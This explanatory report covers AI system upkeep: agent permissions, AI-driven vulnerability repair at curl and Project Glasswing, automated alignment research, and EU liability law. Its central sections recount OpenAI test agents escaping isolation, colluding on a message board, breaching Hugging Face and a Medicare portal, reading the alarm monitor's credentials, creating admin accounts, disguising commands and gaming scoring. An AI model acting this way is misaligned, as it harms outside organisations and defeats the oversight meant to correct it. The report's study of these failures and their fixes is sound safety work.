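A firm might use an agent to pay supplier invoices that arrive by email. The agent needs to read the invoice mailbox and prepare payments, but it doesn't need to open personnel files or write to strangers. If the firm withholds those last two permissions, a malicious invoice can't make the agent send out salary records, even if the model tries to follow the instructions hidden in it.

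The firm also gives the agent its own account instead of letting it use an employee's. The firm can then identify the agent's actions in the log and cancel the account without locking anyone out.

A person approves any payment to a new bank account, because money sent to a thief is hard to recover. Small payments to known suppliers go through automatically, so there are few enough approval requests for somebody to read. Chen and colleagues note that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation, so the firm should decide which actions need approval based on their consequences.

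The NSA recommends logging the system's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and keeping log backups that nobody can alter. This matters more for an agent than for most software, because an agent with wide access might be able to edit the logs of its own actions.

The firm must also be able to stop the agent. The NSA advises organisations to prepare to block suspicious users or disconnect all inbound connections in a major incident. That keeps outsiders out, but if the agent itself is misbehaving, the firm also has to cut its outgoing connections. A rehearsal might show that the firm can cancel the agent's account in a minute, but that a batch of payments submitted at noon will still go out at five o'clock. Restoring an earlier version of the model would not recover that money.

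The NSA's guidance mentions prompt injection only once, as an example of bad input to screen out. Screening works well for a postcode field, where software can reject anything that isn't a postcode, but much less well for an email, which may legitimately contain instructions to its human reader.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's website, where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing its models with ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model it had trained to be highly persistent.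 Its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

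Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that OpenAI's own agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

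The alarm of 19 July was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this break-in played no part in the earlier attack on Hugging Face, but it led the company to the source of that attack. Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, since it had the server name, but OpenAI's supervision of the original tests had revealed nothing about Hugging Face in nine days.

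### The earlier warnings

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the alarm to ExploitGym and saw that agents were passing messages to each other, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

A second alarm came on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with the known weaknesses blocked. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

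Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. More monitoring would help with the missed signs, but on 27 June the monitoring worked and the people who investigated let the test continue, probably because an alarm about hacking is expected during a hacking test. The repair of 5 July failed because responders fixed only the weaknesses they had found, much as Waymo did with its school-bus software, and the agents found others.

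On 19 July, responders were also slow compared with the agents. The alarm came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alarm.

OpenAI has since set itself a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July this rule would have meant a pause by about 13:00, before the agents read the secrets. In June responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have to show that the alarm was false. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless research, and staff under pressure may be tempted to call an alarm false too quickly.

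OpenAI also says its current monitoring software, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI improved its search for this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well the software would detect something new. METR did not check the claim, because its investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or planned repairs.

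### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI says its agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to the test online, but METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. However, they assumed the scoring software would also check whether they had used the intended method. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to get around.

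If METR is right, protecting the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack. METR supports its account with the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work and reasoning. There was so much material that METR had AI agents do much of the reading, though it describes them as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public details from METR's report, but METR says no unexplained removal affected its conclusions.

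Both accounts put much of the blame on faulty test questions. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

A person might report that an impossible task was broken, but these agents kept working. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the message board. The agents' messages also drew other agents away from their assigned tasks. This part of the incident resembles prompt injection, although no outsider wrote the messages.

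### Repairing the model, the environment and the software around them

Maintaining an agent means maintaining the model, its environment and the software that connects them. Chen and colleagues warn that a failure may appear in one place but be caused in another. In EchoLeak, the model followed a stranger's instruction, but Microsoft blocked the attack by changing the service around the model. OpenAI had to work on the model, the environment and the connecting software.

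The first repairs were to the environment. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Cancelling only the agents' original credentials would have left those accounts working. OpenAI then rebuilt the affected systems, removed the shared service from the test environment and began to add separate layers of isolation, so that an agent could not escape through a single weakness. An easy further repair would be to check whether each unsolved task can be solved and remove those that cannot.

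OpenAI is developing a way for the software surrounding its models to stop tests across the company by type of agent or task. The need for this was clear in July, when OpenAI reported on the 23rd that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but found and shut down another version on the 29th.

OpenAI also tested the instructions and software that it normally puts around its public models. In preliminary experiments, these made a model over 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym. If the same reduction had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, about seven of the 700 agents would still have taken part, and one successful agent could have shared its findings with others.

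The model is the hardest part to repair, because OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI now plans to penalise such behaviour during training and to make agents less easily influenced by messages from unverified sources. It will be hard to tell whether this works, because a retrained model may only have learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that OpenAI tested for.

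METR also found behavior that makes repairs harder to check. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, for example by making one command look like another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its scoring and monitoring software ultimately received. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. An operator can reduce the problem of disguised actions by recording what an agent does from outside the environment it controls.

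Hugging Face also had repairs to make, because agents had run code on 41 of its servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained keys to its cloud accounts and internal network. It had to replace the exposed keys, fix the weaknesses in its own software and make sure that no altered code remained. JFrog had to patch its product, the shared service that OpenAI had used. OpenAI reported the first weakness to JFrog on 6 July and later helped test the patches.

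### The pauses in training

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. For two weeks it also paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as it announced on 18 August. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

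On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. The company told the Associated Press that it would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

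The September incident was far less serious than the July attack, and OpenAI noticed it much sooner. But an agent could still get past at least one network restriction after the summer's repairs. A pause gives engineers time to strengthen the environment, but they can only learn how well the repairs work by running capable agents again.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to discover another break-in. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine for an internal test got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" when the site refused it information. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file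 names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

Documents released to the Australian parliament on 23 November show how long the response took. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The agency's security team read the email about 35 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

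| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 June 2026, Australian time |
| Affected organisation learned of it | By 16 July, on its own | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI learned of it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI sent word | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from first access to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| Time from OpenAI's discovery to its message | Same day | At least 29 days |

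Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, which gave OpenAI's investigators something to compare with their own evidence, but Services Australia did not notice its own breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI began the review that found the breach only after the attack on Hugging Face, and might not have done so otherwise.

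OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first makes some sense, since a mistaken warning wastes a security team's time and the company has now notified more than 100 organisations. But anyone else who found the weakness during those 29 days could have used it too. Kwon conceded that it would have been better to send a warning with incomplete information.

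Albanese also objected that OpenAI had written to a public mailbox. Services Australia had set up that mailbox for security reports, so OpenAI's choice was understandable, but OpenAI should have followed up because the email was about one of its own agents breaking into a government system. The government was also at fault, since Services Australia took five days to confirm the weakness and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for another four. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also examine why government systems had not detected the access.

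The portal was old, so the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer data website. This may be safer than fixing old software one weakness at a time, particularly when most of the data is meant to be public.

In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. They include requiring companies to report AI incidents within a fixed period, with some protection from penalties for those that report promptly, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If the period starts when a company discovers an incident, the rule could have shortened the 29 days before OpenAI's email but not the 54 days before that. To shorten those, companies would have to search their agents' records much sooner, and a company that never searches would have nothing to report. OpenAI said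 the week before the October hearing that its search was costing more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age.

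## AI that finds and repairs software flaws

The skill that OpenAI's agents used to break into Hugging Face can also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. If AI can repair flaws too, it might take over most of the upkeep of AI systems, since much of that upkeep concerns ordinary software. Robots and agents rely on network tools and file readers written by strangers, often volunteers who publish their code as open source, which anyone may use and change. AI has become very good at finding flaws in such code and fairly good at patching them, but the people who check and approve the repairs cannot keep up.

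### Six steps in a repair

Suppose an overlong network message crashes a delivery robot, and an attacker could use the crash to run their own code on the robot. Somebody has to find the flaw, confirm it is real and dangerous, write a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing else, approve it and install it on every robot. Automation has advanced much further on the early steps than on the late ones.

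| Step | What software does in late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Scans whole programs and reports thousands of possible flaws | Choose what to scan |
| Confirming | Often writes a short program that triggers the flaw | Decide whether it matters, and how much |
| Writing the patch | Drafts many patches, some of them usable as they are | Correct or replace many drafts |
| Checking | Runs existing tests and comments on proposed changes | Look for damage that no test covers |
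| Approving | Very little in open-source projects | Decide whether the change goes in |
| Installing | Updates servers and many devices automatically | Update the rest, or choose to wait |

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a two-year competition that tested the early steps. Seven teams had built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. Teams earned points for finding flaws, proving they existed and patching them correctly, as well as for speed and accuracy.

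DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 (86 percent) of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in real programs and patched 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. These totals combine the results of all seven systems, so a single system would have done less well. The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

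The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C code. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws, according to CyberScoop. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, and it is surprising because the systems had done about equally well on planted flaws in the two languages. Results on planted flaws may therefore be a poor guide to how well such systems repair real ones, at least in C.

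DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost per success, and a success could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, or an assessment of a bug report. The teams spent about $359,000 altogether on computing and language models, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. A single system would probably spend less per flaw, since several teams may have paid to repair the same one. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems or the time of the maintainers, the people responsible for each open-source project. The contest ended before maintainers had to approve or install anything.

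### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began a much larger effort in April 2026. Under Project Glasswing, about 50 partners searched their own software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not yet consider safe to release to the public. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of the affected projects, who had patched 75. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were still within the 90 days that a finder usually allows before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers release patches without announcing them, so Anthropic had probably missed a few. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked the company to slow down.

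By 2 November, the latest count, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, or 12 percent. Based on the figures in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, only about 2,500 findings had reached a maintainer by late August, so perhaps half the reports were less than 90 days old, which partly explains why so few flaws had been patched. But even if every patch was for one of the older reports, only about a quarter of those flaws had been fixed.

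By November, Claude had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real, but only 1,862 of those had been sent to maintainers. Some of the rest duplicated known bugs, and others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. Anthropic sent another 3,225 to maintainers without outside review, so these may include false alarms. The company says independent human review is the step that limits how fast the process can go.

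In the firms' success rate of 94 percent, a finding counts as real even if the maintainer would never fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, compared severity ratings in Anthropic's public ledger. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent of the same flaws those ratings. He also found 421 patches on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in its ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some of the dashboard's totals fell in November because the company had discovered that many of its reports duplicated one another.

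The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company withheld its data and asked people to trust it. The ledger partly answers this objection because it contains a digital fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can compare with the details when Anthropic publishes them. A match shows that the company has not changed the finding since recording it, but not that the finding was important.

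Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. These companies can assign paid staff to the work and approve the patches themselves, while volunteers have to interpret strangers' reports in their spare time. A robot maker with its own engineers could therefore benefit from AI repair sooner than the open-source projects whose code its robots use.

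### What the reports look like to curl

curl is an open-source tool that transfers data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that it runs in 30 billion installations, including cars, drones and toy robots.

In 2025, people seeking curl's cash rewards for reporting security flaws sent it a growing number of worthless reports written by AI. According to LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg added a form requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting to it. He also banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. curl ended the rewards on 1 February 2026.

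By April the worthless reports had almost disappeared, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Between 15 and 16 percent of reports now described a real vulnerability, about the same share as before AI. But there were twice as many reports as in 2025, and by late May the project was receiving more than one a day (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). Stenberg considers this a harder problem than the worthless reports, because his team has to investigate every accurate report.

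In May somebody with access to Mythos scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, his team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing, although he thought AI tools in general were far better than older code analysers.

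That verdict is fair for one program, but curl was a hard test because its developers had already made between 200 and 300 fixes after scans with other AI tools, which left fewer easy flaws. In Firefox, Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities with Mythos as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Other companies' tools have produced results similar to Anthropic's on curl. In *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, Stenberg describes a week-long review by an engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, that produced 22 issues. When he wrote the email, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

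On 5 November, an automatic scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers found that 41 were real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities and the other 36 were ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but Stenberg writes that more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

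### How the queue grows

A simple calculation with assumed figures shows why finding more flaws does not by itself make software safer. If the same numbers of flaws and reviews recur every month, the number of patches waiting is:

backlog = (confirmed flaws per month − patches reviewed per month) × months

If a model finds 500 new flaws a month and maintainers can review only 100 patches, the backlog grows by 400 a month and reaches 2,400 after six months. A flaw found then would wait two years if the maintainers worked in order. If a better model doubled discovery to 1,000 flaws a month, the backlog after six months would be 5,400. A tool that wrote every patch instantly would leave the backlog at 2,400, because maintainers would still have to review each patch.

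After only one month, the queue holds 400 patches, or four months' work, so new reports will start to reach the usual 90-day limit and become public before anyone has approved a repair. Attackers may not need to wait for publication, since they can run similar tools themselves.

Maintainers can protect users by reviewing the most serious flaws first. If 50 of the 500 are serious, they can deal with all 50 each month and spend the rest of their time on minor ones, so the growing backlog contains only minor flaws. But this depends on accurate severity ratings. A tool that labels 450 of the 500 as serious, much as Claude did in the cases Garrity compared, gives maintainers little help in deciding which to review first.

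Automated approval would help more. If software could safely approve four out of five patches, people would have only 100 a month left to review, and the queue would stop growing. Discovery might also slow as tools find most of the old flaws in a program, though programmers keep adding new ones. Even if the rate fell to 50 a month after the first six months, the maintainers would need another four years to clear the 2,400 patches already in the queue.

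Anthropic's real figures suggest a similar wait. Its count of patches rose from 421 around the end of August to 629 on 2 November, or about 21 a week. At that rate, the other 4,458 reported flaws would take four years to patch, even if no more arrived. The actual wait should be shorter, because some reports are false alarms and maintainers will decide others aren't worth fixing.

curl's maintainers have started to change their rules to cope. Since 26 October 2026 they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Attackers can then read about these flaws before a patch exists, a cost that Stenberg acknowledges but sees no way to avoid. In April he had thought curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and by mid-November it had confirmed 81.

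### Checking, approving and installing

Computers have run software tests automatically for decades, and AI reviewers now also comment on proposed changes to curl. Stenberg says that the code would be worse without them, but that they don't replace human reviewers. When curl publishes a repair, outside researchers immediately use AI to look for mistakes in it, but users may have installed the new version before the researchers find any.

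Approval is hard to automate because a mistake can spread widely. Whoever accepts a change to curl decides what billions of machines will run, and an attacker could disguise a harmful change as a repair. Automated approval could sensibly start with narrow repairs, such as limiting the length of a message, where tests can cover most of what might go wrong.

An approved patch still has to reach the machines that need it. The curl project brought a release forward to 14 October because of one significant flaw, and fixed 21 others in the same version (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). A robot that uses curl stays vulnerable until its maker adds the new version to the robot's software and the robot installs it, which can take a long time, as it did for Fiat Chrysler's customers. Anthropic's total of 629 patches covers repairs that maintainers have released, whether or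 not machines have received them. In a later post, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes.

### Repairing a model's behaviour

Engineers usually have to retrain a chat assistant that flatters its users, because there may be no faulty line of code to correct. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested whether AI agents could do the retraining.

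The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. They proposed training methods and data meant to improve a model's scores on several safety tests at once without making it much less capable. Their strongest methods reduced the failures significantly, and the improvements carried over to a test held back from the agents, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In the same study, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

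This is good evidence that AI can do some of the maintenance on AI models. The comparison with people is less convincing, because eight hours is a short time for research. The people also had to submit a single one-shot method, while the agents' result comes from their strongest methods, so part of the agents' advantage may have come from having more attempts.

A larger limitation is that people had already identified all ten failures and built tests for them. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and an agent told to raise user ratings could have made the flattery worse. Agents like those in the study could have helped only after people had noticed the problem, decided it was a fault and found a way to measure it.

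*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even if no agent deliberately sabotages the research, automated research could look convincing and still contain serious mistakes that nobody notices. Much of the work requires judgements that are hard to check, so people and agents might miss the same error and confidently release an unsafe model. This is an argument, not an experimental result. The held-back test in the Fellows' study gives some protection against such errors, but only for behaviour that a test can measure.

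### Who decides what counts as a fault

Even if AI eventually performs all six steps well, people may still have to decide what the software is for. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defends this view, arguing that human judgement is a structural requirement for any AI system meant to serve people.

The argument begins with a monitor that can read everything in a system's records. Suppose two runs leave identical records, but only one of them served the intended goal. The monitor must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same records. For example, an invented reference in a scientific article can look exactly like a real one, and a reader can tell them apart only by searching for the cited paper.

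By itself, this shows only that the monitor needs outside information. That information need not come from a person, since a program could search for the cited paper. Li and colleagues reach their conclusion by adding a second claim, that when a system serves human purposes, the authority to set or change those purposes must come from people or institutions. This claim is about legitimacy rather than what machines can do, so even a perfectly reliable AI maintainer would not refute it.

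curl shows how the standard can change while the code stays the same. In autumn 2026 its maintainers began to raise the bar for a low-severity vulnerability, because they were tired of handling flaws that would almost never harm a user. A bug that counted as a vulnerability in spring might therefore be just a bug in November.

### Keeping the authority without doing the work

People could keep this authority and still do almost none of the upkeep. A city council can set the rules for taxis without ever repairing one. Li and colleagues accept that machines can carry out the work and the routine checks once people have validated them. They also give a formula for how many steps an AI system can take between outside checks:

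*L* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down

Here *p* is the chance that each step is correct if the earlier ones were, and *τ* is the required chance that every step before the next check is correct. If *p* is 95 percent and *τ* is 50 percent, the system can take 13 steps between checks. If *p* rises to 99.9 percent, it can take 692. A more reliable system therefore needs fewer checks, and a validated program can do many of those that remain.

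Requiring a person to approve every patch could make the results worse. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two on its own. If an AI reviewer became clearly better than curl's maintainers, the maintainers might reject more good patches than bad ones when they overruled it.

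The strongest reason for people to keep reviewing some reports and patches themselves is that they learn when their standards are wrong. curl's maintainers tightened their standard for what counts as a vulnerability after reading hundreds of reports, most of which were trivial. A committee that saw only a monthly total of repaired flaws might have been pleased with the same results. People who never review a patch may also lose the skill to do it, as Bainbridge feared would happen to control-room workers.

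Maintainers could instead review a small random sample. In the earlier example, with 500 patches a month, they might examine ten in full and leave the rest to software. That would keep them in practice and show them what kinds of flaws the system was repairing, but it would be only a rough check on quality. After six months they would have examined 60 patches, and even if all 60 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 5 percent, or 25 bad patches a month. They could learn more by also reviewing extra patches from the riskiest parts of the program.

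## Who the law holds responsible for upkeep

Even if software eventually does most repairs, an injured person will still need someone to sue, and a regulator someone to fine. European law generally requires developers to supply fixes and operators to follow the instructions, monitor the system and stop it when it becomes dangerous. The United States leaves much more of this to contracts. The hardest cases arise when the developer has released a patch but the operator has not installed it.

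| Law or code | Developer | Operator | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Build in oversight and security, monitor after sale | Assign overseers, monitor, suspend if dangerous | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Supply security updates, report exploited weaknesses | No duty as a user | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest |
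| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people injured by defects, including missing updates | Liable only if it substantially modifies the product | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Answer for how the vehicle drives | Oversee journeys with no responsible person aboard | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| UK AI cyber security code | Supply and test updates | Deliver updates, keep logs | Voluntary since 31 January 2025 |
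| US memorandum M-25-22 | Whatever the contract requires | Federal agencies seek terms on monitoring and updates | New purchases from about October 2025 |

### The developer's duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act calls the developer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer". Its upkeep duties cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists product safety laws. AI in a product they cover can be high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do.

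*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they run. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. For example, a robot maker might fit a stop button and tell the buyer how many people are needed to watch a fleet.

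The system must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle". A sepsis model that was accurate when the hospital bought it could therefore fall short of the law years later because of drift. The article also requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and systems to be protected against attacks such as data poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading examples in the training data.

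The provider can discover this only with data from real use. *Article 72* (2024), as reproduced by Springlex, requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how their systems perform, some of which may come from deployers. This would make it harder for a company to sell a model and wait for university researchers to find its weaknesses. But the company would still do the analysis itself, and its figures may be more favourable than an outsider's, as Epic's were.

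The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*. A 2026 amendment replaced the template with guidance, due by 2 September 2027.

### What operators must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents, starting with the provider.

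A hospital that uses a sepsis alert classed as high-risk would have all these duties. It would need to give someone the power to switch the alert off, as the University of Michigan's committee did with its alert in April 2020. Six months of logs should be enough to investigate most incidents, but they would be of little use for studying drift over several years.

Article 26 doesn't expressly require deployers to install patches, so that duty depends on the provider's instructions. If the instructions call for security updates within a week, a deployer that waits a month has broken the law, but if they don't mention updates, the case against the deployer is weaker. Because the provider writes the instructions, it can add to the deployer's work, for example, by asking a small hospital to retest a model every month. Article 14 limits this to measures that are appropriate for a deployer to carry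 out, but nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will apply that limit.

### When an operator becomes the provider

An operator that changes a system can take over the developer's legal duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this can happen when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

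A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count if the provider specified and assessed them in advance. FDA's change control plans work similarly. A hospital that tunes a sepsis model as the maker instructs would probably remain a deployer, but it might become the provider if it retrained the model with new inputs that it chose itself.

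It is still unclear which changes count as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, noted in June that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this. Until then, a cautious hospital may leave a drifting model alone, because repairing it could give the hospital a developer's legal duties, which it cannot meet.

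The original provider must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. For example, the maker of a chat assistant could forbid this in its terms of use. A company that then turned the assistant into a recruitment tool would take on the provider's duties without a right to the documents it needed to fulfil them.

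Component suppliers must agree in writing to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and help it needs. Open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The exemption is fair to volunteers such as curl's maintainers, who never agreed to maintain other people's robots, but it means the robot maker has to examine the code or pay someone else to do it. Bengio and colleagues argue that no single actor can ensure the safety of AI agents because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects.

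### The postponement and its side effects

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards were available, but CERRE reports that the legislators chose fixed dates.

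If a system is already in use when the law's duties begin, they apply only if its design later undergoes "significant changes", although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 anyway. This exemption spares companies from reassessing thousands of existing products at once, but it also gives a private hospital, for example, a legal reason not to improve an old, inaccurate model. A deadline for all older systems would remove much of this incentive.

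The start date for monitoring after sale is less clear. The amending law postpones parts of Chapter III of the Act, but the monitoring duty is in Article 72, which belongs to Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* concludes that monitoring and incident reporting have applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in some Annex I products. A court might be reluctant to accept this reading, because companies would have to monitor high-risk products two years before the rules that classify them as high-risk take effect.

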